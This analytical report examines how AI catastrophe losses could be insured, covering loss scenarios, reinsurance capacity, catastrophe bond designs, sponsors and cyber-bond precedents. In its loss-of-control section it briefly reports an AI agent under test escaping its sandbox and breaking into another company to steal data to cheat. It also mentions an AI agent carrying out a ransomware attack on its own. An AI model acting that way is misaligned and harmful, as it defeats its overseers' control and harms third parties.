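The Lloyd's scenario models a cyberattack in general, so applying it to AI is an analogy. AI might change the scenario's inputs by letting attackers reach more systems before anyone can repair them. Laux and colleagues describe an unsophisticated attacker who used AI tools in early 2026 to break into more than 600 security devices in at least 55 countries. In July 2026 an AI agent carried out a ransomware attack by itself, from breaking in to demanding payment. These cases make a large attack more plausible, but both were far smaller than the attack in the Lloyd's scenario.

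For mass injury claims, the estimate is a guess at the number of people hurt, multiplied by an average award based on real cases. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a fatal crash in which the driver was using its Autopilot software. About 410 awards of that size would total $100 billion. The robotaxi company Cruise paid $8 million to $12 million after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. At $10 million each, 10,000 injuries would also total $100 billion.

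Underwriters do not seem to expect injuries on that scale soon. In a survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, they rated AI-related claims under professional indemnity, accident and health, and cyber policies as plausible, but thought a product recall caused by AI errors highly unlikely at present. Injury losses could still grow quickly without any new accident. Trout and colleagues note that a single appeal ruling that made AI developers liable for more kinds of harm would raise the cost of many existing policies at once.

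Victims could also win their cases and go unpaid, because a company can pay only as much as its assets and insurance allow. Anthropic warns in the filing for its stock market listing that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the insurance available, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Some of the company's promises to compensate others have no upper limit. Its insurance did not cover all of the $1.5 billion copyright settlement, so a single AI company can exhaust its cover long before the insurance industry runs out of capital.

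### Biological attacks and loss of control

AI could help someone design or release a dangerous pathogen, and the usual way to estimate the cost is to compare it with a natural pandemic. Trout and colleagues put the direct health losses from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion in the United States alone. A total that large is probably mostly a value placed on lives and health rather than expenses that anyone could claim from an insurer.

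Lloyd's (2024) modelled a future pandemic and measured lost output instead. The average loss across three versions of the scenario was $13.6 trillion over five years, with a range of $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion. Both figures are analogies for an AI-assisted attack, which could be much smaller than COVID-19 if the pathogen spread poorly, or worse if its designer chose it for its lethality. Neither figure accounts for how likely AI makes such an attack.

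Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system whose goals conflict with theirs. A minor case occurred in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent being tested found previously unknown software bugs, escaped its closed environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal information that would help it cheat. Incidents like this could produce ordinary cyber claims. At the other extreme, some experts warn of human extinction. None of these sources gives a dollar estimate for the cases in between, and there is no past event to use as an analogy.

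### Where the $100 billion figure comes from

Trout and colleagues give the best-known estimate of the total loss from an AI catastrophe. They think a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years. Most of the loss would come from the reaction to the disaster, as insurers suddenly withdrew cover, businesses stopped adopting AI, regulators clamped down and investors pulled out.

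They compare this with the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which insurers stopped covering terrorism, which halted construction projects and airlines that needed the cover. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* puts insured losses from the attacks at more than $40 billion, and notes that the $100 billion is a risk scenario, not a forecast.

The comparison with the September 11 attacks supports the idea that indirect losses can add greatly to direct damage, but it gives less support for a total as large as $3 trillion. In 2026 dollars, Trout and colleagues estimate the 2001 losses at $14 billion for lives, $42 billion for property and about $150 billion in total, including lost output. The total was about 2.7 times the direct damage to lives and property. At that ratio, $100 billion of direct damage would lead to a total loss of about $270 billion.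 A $3 trillion loss from the same damage would require a ratio of 30.

The ratio could be higher. The US government intervened after 2001, and the economy now relies heavily on AI investment. The leading AI companies have produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since late 2022. But the figure in the trillions comes from an analogy with cyber scenarios like the one from Lloyd's, and the $100 billion figure is essentially a guess. Several of the report's contributors, including its lead author, work for a company that sells AI insurance and would gain customers if more people worried about such losses.

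### Losses against capital

The table compares these figures with three pools of capital from 2026: all reinsurer capital by Aon's count ($800 billion), the catastrophe bond market ($67.6 billion) and the 1% share that AI cover might attract at first ($6.9 billion). The last column shows how much of each loss a $500 million bond would cover.

| Loss | Size | Basis | ÷ $800bn | ÷ $67.6bn | ÷ $6.9bn | $500m bond covers |
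|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage, insured, high estimate | $1.5bn | Estimate of a real event | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 33% |
| Hypothetical 14-day AI outage, insured | $40bn | Guess | 0.05 | 0.6 | 5.8 | 1.3% |
| Severe AI disaster, direct damage | $100bn | Guess | 0.125 | 1.5 | 14 | 0.5% |
| Attack on a payments system, lost output | $3.5trn | Cyber model, used as an analogy | 4.4 | 52 | 507 | 0.014% |
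| COVID-19, US health losses | $10trn | Analogy | 12.5 | 148 | 1,449 | 0.005% |
| Pandemic, lost output | $13.6trn | Pandemic model, used as an analogy | 17 | 201 | 1,971 | 0.004% |

The losses in the last three rows far exceed what reinsurers or bond investors could pay. No one would ask them to pay these totals, because most lost output and most harm to health are uninsured. The ratios therefore measure how much of the damage private capital could pay for if policies covered all of it, not how close the insurance industry would come to bankruptcy.

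In the $100 billion disaster, insurers would pay $10 billion to $20 billion if they owed 10% to 20% of the direct damage, the share that Parametrix estimated for large companies after the CrowdStrike outage. Reinsurers could probably absorb that, but businesses and the public would bear the other $80 billion to $90 billion.

### Where private capital stops being adequate

Private capital would probably become inadequate if a single AI event caused about $50 billion of insured losses, just below the $54 billion to $124 billion range for traditional reinsurers' free capital. Reinsurers could pay more, but losses somewhere in that range would leave many of them without the financial strength their ratings require. They would then have strong reasons to stop selling AI cover when demand for it was high.

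Trout and colleagues set the limit a little lower. They expect catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars to strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity, and they consider much larger ones nearly uninsurable by private markets. They give no calculation for this. The two estimates differ by less than the uncertainty in either, so a sponsor could reasonably plan on a limit between $30 billion and $50 billion.

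The $50 billion threshold rests on several assumptions:

- It counts only insured losses. If insurers owed 10% to 20% of the direct damage, the damage itself would be $250 billion to $500 billion.
- It assumes that reinsurers bear nearly all of the claims. If primary insurers paid a large share from their own capital, the industry could take a bigger loss.
- It assumes that the free capital is still free when the event happens. A severe hurricane season could use it up, and natural disasters need more of it every year. Verisk's estimate of their average insured cost rose by $19 billion in a year, according to Howard (2026), in *Global Insured Catastrophe Losses Expected to Average $171 Billion Annually*.
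- It assumes that reinsurers' own investments hold their value. A disaster that destroyed confidence in AI could cause a stock market crash and reduce the capital just as the claims arrived.

The threshold also applies to claims that reach reinsurers through all the policies they already support, many of which do not mention AI. Cover bought specifically for AI catastrophes would run out much sooner, at the initial $5 billion to $7 billion. A buyer who wants more has to wait for the market to grow or find money elsewhere, most obviously from a government.

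### Losses that money cannot repair

Even unlimited capital would not be enough for the most extreme catastrophes. An insurance payout gives the victim a claim on goods and services that other people produce, so it works only if most of the economy is undamaged and the money still buys something. After a hurricane in Florida, builders and materials can come from other states. If an AI catastrophe shut down power, payments and trade across the world, no undamaged region would be large enough to supply the rest. Insurers would also have to sell investments to pay claims at a time when few people could buy. The safe collateral behind a catastrophe bond would help only as long as governments could honour their debts.

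Human extinction is the limiting case, since no one would be left to make or pay a claim. The price of a catastrophe bond on extinction would give no information about the risk. Investors should accept almost any spread, because they would lose their principal only if they were no longer alive to use it, and the sponsor should pay nothing for a payout it could never use.

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares addressed this problem in a 2023 essay on what he called apocalypse insurance. The argument starts from the principle that people who endanger others should pay for the harm. Nobody could collect after an extinction, so AI companies would have to pay the people at risk beforehand. Each company would pay according to how much danger its work created, which would make reckless projects too expensive to pursue.

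As a rough calculation, suppose an AI project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone in a given year, and a court values each of 8 billion lives at only $1 million. The expected harm is $800 billion a year, or $100 for every person alive. That is as much as all the reinsurance capital that Aon counts.

This is closer to a tax on risk than to insurance, because it transfers no loss to anyone with more capital. Someone would also have to set the probability, and experts disagree about that by far more than a factor of ten. At 1 in 10 million the bill would be $800 million, which a large AI company could pay without changing its plans. Many people would also object that a cheque for $100 does not give a company the right to risk their lives. The argument is still useful against any proposal that treats a large enough bond as an answer to extinction risk, because a bond holds money for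 survivors. If there would be none, only a charge paid in advance could make the company pay for the disaster.

Trout and colleagues suggest a more modest role for insurance. No institution can insure against extinction, but insurers can cover smaller disasters with the same causes, such as an AI system that escapes control and does limited damage. Their premiums and safety conditions might also reduce the larger danger. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, one of the report's contributors, wants courts to go further and award extra damages after a near miss, based on the much greater harm it could have caused. Someone would then pay for part of the uninsurable risk before a catastrophe makes payment impossible, but the smaller disasters would also become harder to insure.

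## Choosing who buys the protection and which losses it covers

In the hypothetical 14-day AI outage, insurers pay $40 billion and the AI company pays only $2 billion. A catastrophe bond protects its sponsor, so the choice of sponsor largely decides which of these losses the bond covers. There are four main candidates for sponsor.

| Sponsor | Main loss | Reason to pay for cover | Main obstacle |
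|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Lawsuits, and promises to compensate customers | Ordinary policies exclude or limit very large losses | Bankruptcy already limits what its shareholders can lose |
| Insurer | Many claims at once under policies that don't mention AI | One event could use up its capital | Excluding AI is cheaper |
| Reinsurer | The same event, arriving through many insurers | It may find little retrocession for AI losses | It can exclude AI when contracts renew |
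| Government | Emergency aid, bailouts and victims no one else pays | It would bear much of the cost anyway | It can usually borrow after a disaster |

### Why bankruptcy limits a developer's demand

In both published proposals for AI catastrophe bonds, the developer is the sponsor because it has the most control over how safe its models are. Developers also have some reason to want cover, since seven families sued AI developers in November 2025, alleging that their chatbots had caused psychosis and encouraged suicide. Reti and Weil argue in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that developers may want protection from much larger claims even before courts have settled what they owe.

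A company's shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm for which it would be liable. The harm averages $1 billion a year, but the shareholders' loss averages only $100 million. Cover for the full $100 billion would cost at least $1 billion a year, and nine-tenths of any payout would compensate victims for harm the company couldn't otherwise have paid for.

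A small bond is an even worse deal for these shareholders. With $500 million of cover, the developer would still owe $99.5 billion and go bankrupt. The victims would share $10.5 billion instead of $10 billion. The shareholders would lose everything with or without the bond, and would also have paid the spread. The bond helps them only if the harm is below $10.5 billion.

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause. Trout (2025) asks in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* which AI developers would be judgment-proof against a $20 billion liability, roughly the most a company can insure commercially. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were hard to classify because they would have had to raise the money from investors just after a disaster.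 These judgments are based on finances from mid-2025, and Anthropic has since filed for a stock market listing, so the answer for the largest start-ups may have changed.

Trout concludes that bankruptcy distorts most leading developers' decisions less than the race for market share does. That seems right for a $20 billion loss, but $20 billion is only the limit on insurance, and the harm could exceed it. Many more companies would be unable to pay the damages from a $100 billion disaster.

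The richest developers have a different reason not to buy. They can pay for moderate losses themselves, often through a captive, which is an insurance company owned by the business it insures and covering only that business. A bond would interest them mainly for losses too large to absorb comfortably but too small to bankrupt them. Alphabet used catastrophe bonds for earthquake cover in 2020, but this is only a partial precedent because an earthquake would destroy Alphabet's own property, while most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on other people.

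### How mandatory cover would change this

A legal requirement to carry cover makes a developer pay in advance for harm beyond its own worth. If the hypothetical developer had to carry $50 billion of cover, it would pay at least $500 million a year, five times what its shareholders would lose in an average year without the cover. It would then have a strong reason to become safer, provided that doing so lowered its premium. Trout reviews research on environmental damage that gives strong evidence that companies take less care when bankruptcy limits their losses, and a study of drilling companies found that mandatory insurance can help.

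The AI Frontiers proposal suggests that regulators could require developers to have a minimum amount of catastrophe bond cover to get a licence, much as they require nuclear plants and offshore drillers to show that they can pay for accidents. Trout prefers to require cover only from the few most advanced developers and only for named catastrophes, but with a minimum of $2 billion for each developer. Policies could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or harm from biological weapons. Cover from a captive, an insurer that the developer owns, would not count, because no outsider would be checking the developer's work. Requiring about $100 million of cover from a much larger group of companies would achieve less, because that cover would mostly pay for small losses that insurers already accept.

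Developers might not be able to buy enough cover. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might offer a few hundred million dollars per developer, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit, but that the market would probably fail much beyond $500 million. If five developers each needed $2 billion of cover, the total would be $10 billion, more than the $5 billion to $7 billion that reinsurers and investors together might provide at first. A government that imposed the rule too early could halt AI development because no one would sell the cover, an outcome Trout also wants to avoid.

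The law could instead make developers hold a minimum amount of assets. Economic theory is divided on whether this is better than requiring insurance. An asset requirement may work better when care mainly reduces the chance of an accident, and insurance when care mainly reduces the damage. Trout's employer sells AI insurance and would benefit from an insurance mandate, although it did not fund the research.

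### What existing policies cover and exclude

Demand for a bond also depends on the cover that developers already have. Trout lists three types of policy: technology errors and omissions, which covers faulty products and services; commercial general liability, which covers injuries and property damage; and cyber. Insurance brokers expect these policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far, such as false output and copyright violations. But the policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payout for any one claim to much less than the policy's total.

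Developers seldom disclose how much cover they hold. Among the AI-specific policies that Leung and colleagues list, the largest limits are $50 million and $25 million. Anthropic's insurance fell short of its copyright settlement. Trout believes existing policies are far below a $2 billion requirement.

Ordinary policies are also becoming narrower. Leung and colleagues compare the main AI exclusions with their list of 55 AI threats:

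| Exclusion | Policies affected | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Verisk's standard wording, available since January 2026 | General liability policies of any US insurer that adopts it | 3 threats on a cautious reading, many more on a literal one |
| W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' liability, professional errors and fiduciary liability | 39 threats |
| Exclusions for design professionals | Professional errors by architects, engineers and similar firms | 33 threats |
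| Filings by AIG, Great American, Cincinnati Financial and others | Varies by insurer | 3 threats clearly, though much of the wording isn't public |

US regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms insurers have filed, according to Trout and colleagues. Each new exclusion gives developers and their customers more reason to look for other cover but gives the insurer less reason to sponsor a bond.

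### Insurers and reinsurers as sponsors

An insurer whose policies do not exclude AI losses may have to pay for them even though it never priced them into its premiums. Courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the policyholder's favour, and many insurers may not realise how much risk they carry. Trout and colleagues cite one survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one in five businesses said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

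That lack of knowledge makes a bond hard to arrange, since investors would want to know how many of the sponsor's customers rely on the same model. An insurer that did know could exclude the risk at the next renewal, which costs less than paying a spread for three years. But exclusions are not fully reliable. An insurer might exclude losses caused by a model provider's failure and then find that, without detailed technical logs, no one can tell whether the model or the customer's own software was at fault. A bond would protect the insurer if it then had to pay thousands of claims it believed it had excluded.

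The threat to a reinsurer is that the same failure could bring claims from insurers in many countries. Leung and colleagues think reinsurers must either treat the failure of a major model like a named storm, with a limit on total losses and cover similar to a catastrophe bond, or exclude it and make insurers buy separate cover. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) expect that society-wide AI incidents might lead insurers to pass their liability to investors through catastrophe bonds.

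Without a mandate, a reinsurer or a large insurer is probably the most likely first sponsor. It would owe the claims under contracts it has already signed, it has to satisfy rating agencies that it can pay them, and it may have sponsored catastrophe bonds before. Even so, Leung and colleagues expect four other kinds of protection against model failure to develop before bonds: contractual promises from AI providers, backup models, captives or mutual pools, and reinsurance pools. They expect only a government scheme to come later. They think the main thing a bond still needs is an agreed trigger.

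### Governments as sponsors

Governments often pay for uninsured disasters and can arrange beforehand how much they will pay. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe how the US terrorism insurance programme does this. Certain insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses. After an attack, each insurer pays a deductible, set as a percentage of its premiums, and a share of the losses above it. If damage is extreme, the federal government pays most of the rest. When total insured losses stay below thresholds set by law, the Treasury must recover much or all of its spending through surcharges on later commercial premiums.

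A rich government has little reason to sponsor a bond as well. It can borrow after a disaster, whereas bond investors may charge several times the expected loss every year. A country that would struggle to borrow quickly has a better case, because the bond's collateral would be available at once.

Governments could help other sponsors more cheaply. Every year the US terrorism programme describes an imaginary attack and requires insurers to estimate what they would owe. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI catastrophes and note that the terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Insurers would have to estimate their AI exposure, which they need to know before they can sponsor a bond. But Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge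 that an AI catastrophe could spread in ways that no single scenario captures.

### Two proposals for bonds sponsored by developers

Under the AI Frontiers proposal, a developer would set up an SPV and pay investors a base rate plus a surcharge. The surcharge would be lower for developers that did better on a Catastrophic Risk Index, a rating of safety practices that would work somewhat like a credit rating. An industry consortium or a standards body would build the index from the work of groups that already test AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. Developers would have to publish information about their risks and submit to outside audits.

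The proposal estimates that investors would put up $350 million to $500 million of collateral for the first bonds if five developers each paid about $10 million a year. It suggests that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years if regulators required cover and investors gained confidence. The bonds could pay out based on court awards, measurable events or total industry losses.

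The other published proposal, also from 2026, is for "AI risk bonds" aimed at the unpredictable behaviour of current systems more than at extreme future catastrophes. For example, an AI system might exploit a loophole in its instructions or keep giving false answers where accuracy matters. Each developer would define the event that triggers its own bond, because a fixed official list would soon be out of date. Accredited auditors would rate the definition and the developer's risk management. If the event happened, the collateral would go directly to the victims.

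This proposal includes a mathematical model of how investors would respond. The AI system's overall impact is a random number, positive or negative, with average μ and a spread of outcomes s. Investors lose everything if the impact is at or below a threshold τ, which is a negative number. With the bell-shaped distribution that the model uses, known as the logistic, the chance of this is:

1 ÷ (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s))

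If μ − τ is 4 and s is 1, the chance is 1.8%. A developer that makes its system safer, so that μ rises by 1, cuts the chance to 0.7%. Making the system more predictable, so that s falls to 0.8, has the same effect. In either case investors accept a lower return, which is how the bond is meant to reward safety and openness.

The formula also shows that the developer can get the same reduction at no cost by defining the disaster narrowly enough to lower τ by 1. A narrower definition makes investors less likely to lose money, so they should accept a lower return, but the proposal assumes they would demand a higher one if the definition were too narrow. The narrow definition hurts the victims, who have no part in the sale. Auditors could give it a lower rating, but the rating would then have to measure how useful the bond is to victims as well as how risky it is for investors. A legal minimum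 for what each bond must cover would be simpler.

### Where the bond fits in a tower of cover

Several sponsors and markets can share the losses from a catastrophe. Insurers often stack layers of cover into a tower, and Trout and colleagues propose one for AI catastrophes, modeled on the US nuclear industry.

Under the Price-Anderson Act, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from a nuclear accident. The companies that operate reactors collectively cover about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the third layer. In simplified form, the scheme would divide losses like this:

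| Damage from an accident | Insurers | Reactor operators together | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300m | $0.3bn | $0 | $0 |
| $5bn | $0.5bn | $4.5bn | $0 |
| $20bn | $0.5bn | $13bn | $6.5bn |

Trout and colleagues say the scheme led insurers to take on more nuclear risk than they otherwise would have, which allowed electricity companies to invest in reactors. The scheme has also earned the government a modest net income so far. By contrast, they call the terrorism programme a straight subsidy, and it may have encouraged insurers and businesses to take less care.

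An AI tower would need more layers because insurers are less willing to cover the risk. In an example with invented figures, a developer might bear the first $100 million of a loss itself. Insurers would cover the next $400 million, a mutual insurer owned by the leading developers the next $2.5 billion, and investors in a catastrophe bond the next $500 million. The government would pay the rest, which would be $1.5 billion in a $5 billion disaster.

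The nuclear comparison is weakest in the industry layer. Dozens of reactors support the nuclear pool, but an AI pool might have only five members. A pool of $13 billion would cost each of them $2.6 billion. The disaster that made these payments necessary could also cut the value of all five companies, since investors and customers might lose confidence in AI generally. An AI pool should therefore collect money in advance, or sponsor the bond itself so that some of its cover does not depend on its members' finances.

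The bond would be the smallest layer above the insurers. That fits the amount of money likely to be available, but it means the tower depends mainly on the pool and the government. Trout and colleagues expect governments to provide most of the cover for society-wide disasters.

### Would the bonds make developers safer?

Any cover can make a developer less careful because someone else pays for its mistakes. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of a $500 million loss, which it could afford to pay, and $3 million a year of safety work would halve that chance. Whether the work is worth doing for the developer depends on the cover.

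| Arrangement | Average yearly saving from the safety work | Worth $3m a year? |
|---|---|---|
| No cover | $5m | Yes |
| Full cover at a fixed price | $0 | No |
| Developer keeps 20% of any loss, fixed price | $1m | No |
| Full cover, priced at four times the expected loss | $20m | Yes |

In the last row, the yearly payment falls from $40 million to $20 million. If the price tracks the risk, a bond can therefore encourage more care than having no cover. Retentions also help, but the 20% share here is too small to restore the incentive by itself. A developer that kept a share of every layer would also have more at stake as a disaster grew than one that paid only the first $100 million.

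The amounts in the AI Frontiers proposal are too small to do much of this. A $10 million premium is less than seven hours of the $13 billion in revenue that OpenAI projected for 2025, and the surcharge would be only part of that premium. The proposal argues that developers could afford the premium because they already spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance. That is a good reason to think they would pay, but it also suggests they would not change their plans to avoid paying. A company that feared losing its lead would probably pay double the premium rather than delay a new model by a week.

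The proposal's answer is that the market would grow. With $5 billion of collateral and the same rates, five developers would each pay $100 million to $140 million a year, and a surcharge on that amount could influence a developer's safety budget. A bad public rating might also drive away a developer's customers or attract regulators' attention, even if the surcharge were trivial. But a standards body could publish the index without any bond, so this benefit is not a strong argument for issuing one.

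The index would also have to estimate the chance of events that have never happened. If five developers each had a 2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be a 36% chance that none of them caused one in ten years. If the yearly chance were 1%, that figure would be 61%. Ten years of results would therefore hardly show whether the index was wrong by a factor of two, although an error of that size would double or halve the expected loss.

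Schwarcz and Wolff raise a similar objection, doubting that insurers can price the risk of individual AI companies when they have struggled to do so for cyberattacks. Trout replies that even a crude premium based on the size and use of a company's systems would discourage it from expanding recklessly, although it would not reward better engineering. Insurers can also improve safety without knowing an exact probability by refusing cover unless a company adopts particular safeguards, as many cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication.

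Nuclear insurance provides some evidence that insurers can rate the risk of rare disasters. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. But reactors change more slowly than AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, which would mean nine doublings during a three-year bond. An index would need frequent updates, and the surcharge would have to change with it. The AI Frontiers proposal acknowledges that the index isn't ready and says the first bonds should be modest and individually designed while the methods improve.

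Developers would probably pay for their own audits, which creates a conflict of interest. Credit rating agencies had the same conflict before 2008, when issuers paid them to rate mortgage securities that later collapsed. To guard against this, the AI risk bond proposal would have a neutral body assign auditors in rotation from an approved list, bar auditors from selling advice to companies they rate, and have a review board recheck a random sample of their reports. Auditors would also certify only that a developer manages its risks well, without trying to predict disasters.

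These rules would make it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient auditor, but they would not stop the whole profession from becoming too lenient. With so few catastrophes to learn from, investors might not notice for decades. Auditors also lose little if they are wrong. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers have better incentives because they pay when they misjudge a risk. Bond investors would pay too, but they are scattered, and each would prefer someone else to do the expensive inspections. A bond would therefore probably do more for safety if it covered losses above a layer held by an insurer or a mutual with its own inspectors and the right to refuse cover.

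## What bonds on cyberattacks, pandemics and terrorism have shown

Investors have already bought bonds covering risks that lacked a long record of losses, including pandemics, terrorism, a bank's own mistakes and cyberattacks, which are the closest case to AI.

| Bond | Sponsor | Issued | Size | When investors lose money | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long Walk Re | Axis, an insurer | November 2023 | $75m | One cyber event costs Axis more than a set amount | No reported payout |
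| PoleStar Re 2026-1 | Beazley, an insurer | December 2025 | $300m | One cyber event costs Beazley more than $500m | Runs to the end of 2028 |
| Pandemic bonds | World Bank | July 2017 | $320m | An outbreak passes set levels of deaths, spread and growth | Paid $132.5m in 2020 |
| Baltic PCC 2026-1 | Pool Re, a terrorism reinsurer | 2026 | £100m | Pool Re's total terrorism losses pass a set amount | No reported payout |
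| Operational Re | Credit Suisse, a bank | 2016 | CHF 220m | The bank's operational losses in a year exceed CHF 3.5bn | No reported payout |

### The first cyber bonds

Insurers sold cyber policies for about 25 years before anyone put the risk into a bond. Woods and Wolff (2024) date standalone cyber insurance to the 1990s, the first parametric cyber product to 2019 and the first cyber catastrophe bond to 2023. Beazley sponsored that bond, a $45 million private deal called Cairney, in January 2023. Insurance Insider ILS's *First cyber bond illuminates ILS challenges but next steps in motion* reports that only a handful of investors took part. Two more private deals that year brought Beazley's total to $81.5 million.

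Sponsors then moved to bonds sold under Rule 144A, which are open to many more institutions. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, found that sponsors and investors preferred this format because it made the bonds easier to sell and resell. Axis issued the first one in November 2023. It covered two years from January 2024 and paid investors 9.75% above the return on a Treasury money market fund. CyberCube analyzed the risk. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that investors wanted more of the bond than Axis was selling, so the company could lower the spread.

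Three more public bonds followed within weeks. Beazley sponsored one of $140 million, Chubb one of $150 million and Swiss Re one of $50 million, which brought the total to $415 million. Axis, Beazley and Chubb used their own losses as the trigger, while Swiss Re used industry losses. Swiss Re's investors would start to lose money only if one event cost insurers $9 billion, and would lose everything at $11.5 billion.

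The reinsurer Hannover Re tried a parametric trigger in a bond that covered outages at cloud computing providers. Parametrix, which monitors cloud services, measured how long any outages lasted. An outage at an AI provider would be a very similar risk. But the bond raised only $13.75 million, far less than any of the four public deals.

None of these bonds appears to have paid out. The first large event after their launch was the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. CyberCube's high estimate of the loss for the whole industry was $1.5 billion, a sixth of the $9 billion needed to trigger Swiss Re's bond. The lack of payouts is good for investors, but it gives them almost no information about whether the models are right about much larger events.

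### Inside Beazley's $300 million bond

Beazley sought $200 million from a cyber catastrophe bond in late 2025 and raised $300 million, a record for the company. The bond has three classes, each covering a share of a different layer of Beazley's losses from a single cyber event. Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* (2025) gives the terms.

| Class | Size | Layer of Beazley's loss | Yearly chance of any loss | Expected loss | Spread |
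|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $140m | $1.0bn to $1.4bn | 0.98% | 0.82% | 7% |
| B | $100m | $600m to $1.0bn | 1.81% | 1.31% | 9% |
| C | $60m | $500m to $600m | 2.33% | 2.05% | 10.5% |

If one event cost Beazley $800 million, class C investors would lose all of their $60 million and class B investors would lose half of their $100 million. Class A investors would lose nothing. Beazley would collect $110 million and need other reinsurance or its own capital to cover the rest.

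Beazley pays $25.1 million a year in spread for all three classes, and the model implies it should recover an average of $3.7 million. Investors have about a 7% chance of losing anything over the three years. These figures come from the modelling firm Moody's RMS, and CyberCube provided a second view (Gallin, 2025, *Beazley closes $300m cyber catastrophe bond*).

Spreads on Beazley's bonds were high at first but fell. Its three public bonds from 2024 paid an average spread of 12.25% on an average expected loss of 1.15%. The 2025 bond paid an average of 8.83%, despite a higher expected loss of 1.39%, by Artemis' calculation. Investors evidently demanded some extra spread because the bonds were new, and demanded less once they had seen a few deals.

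### What counts as one cyber event

Beazley's investors lose money only if a single event costs the company more than $500 million, so the contract has to specify which claims count as one event. This is fairly easy for a hurricane, which has a name, a path and a date, but harder for a cyber event, which often has none of these.

Cyber reinsurance contracts generally group claims by their common cause, such as one piece of malicious code, one flaw in widely used software or one outage at a service provider. Many also set a time limit, and claims that begin after it do not count towards the event. Only investors can see the wording of the PoleStar contracts, but any contract that covers a single event has to define which claims belong to it.

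Beazley's payout can depend on how an event is defined. In a hypothetical case, three criminal gangs discover the same flaw in a popular email program and attack separately over three months, and each gang's attacks cost Beazley $400 million. If the attacks count as one event because they exploit the same flaw, the loss is $1.2 billion. Classes B and C lose all their principal, class A loses half, and Beazley collects $230 million. If each gang's attacks count as a separate event, no event reaches $500 million, so Beazley collects nothing.

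The same question would arise with AI if a fault remained in several versions of a model, or if two providers trained their models on the same bad data.

### Why no public cyber bonds appeared for most of 2026

Despite Beazley's success, no Rule 144A cyber bonds had been issued in 2026 by early September, according to Evans (2026) in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*. Several older bonds were due to mature early that year, and Artemis had not expected their sponsors to renew all of them.

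The main reason was cheap reinsurance. Cyber reinsurance prices fell by 32% at the January 2026 renewals, the steepest drop that Gallagher Re has recorded, according to Insurance Business' *Cyber's great contradiction*. Reinsurers were also offering more of the cover that bonds provide. Most cyber reinsurance is still proportional, but S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* describes growing use of contracts that pay only for large or catastrophic losses. Insurers still wanted protection against extreme events, but they could get it without bonds. In January, one of them bought the first $1 billion tower of such cover.

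S&P also attributes the cyber bond market's small size to plentiful reinsurance, and expects the market to grow if reinsurers run short of capacity (Willard, 2026). That seems right, but it makes bonds a fallback for when reinsurance is scarce. The investment manager Man Group had predicted steady growth in the bond market because reinsurers could not fully meet the demand for cyber cover. Artemis reports that it cited a rise in premiums from $3.9 billion in 2017 to about $15.3 billion in 2024. But in 2026 the supply of reinsurance grew faster than demand.

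The pause seems to be ending. On 23 November 2026, Beazley returned to the market for a fifth public cyber bond, seeking at least $200 million, according to Artemis' *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (2026). But this is weak evidence of a wider recovery, because Beazley was already the most active sponsor in this market, with $670 million of cyber bonds in place at the end of 2025.

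For AI, this suggests that a sponsor should not count on bonds just because the risk is large and growing. Reinsurers might refuse to cover AI risk at first, then compete to sell cover cheaply a few years later. That competition could stall a bond market that had started to develop in the meantime.

### How Claude Mythos Preview affected existing bonds

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find and exploit flaws even in some of the most secure software. The company held it back from general release and gave software firms access so they could fix the flaws first. Investors in Beazley's newest bond had agreed on its price four months earlier, using risk models built before anyone had seen Mythos.

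The chief executive of the insurer Arch thought Anthropic's Mythos model could make cyber losses much faster, larger and more systemic without making cyber insurance unworkable, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Anthropic's Mythos a 'real, current threat' to the cyber market* (2026). Currat, Perry and Yong (2026) say in *Cyber insurance unpacked* that it is too early to know whether attackers or defenders will gain more from such models. They also cite CrowdStrike figures showing that AI-enabled attacks rose by 89% in 2025 and that attackers took an average of 29 minutes to start moving through a network after breaking in.

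Man Group was more reassuring about the bonds, arguing in July that existing cyber bonds should be well protected because they cover single events and start to pay only when losses are very high (Willard, 2026). This is a good argument if AI mainly causes more attacks of ordinary size. A thousand extra ransomware attacks with different causes could cost Beazley a great deal without costing its bond investors anything.

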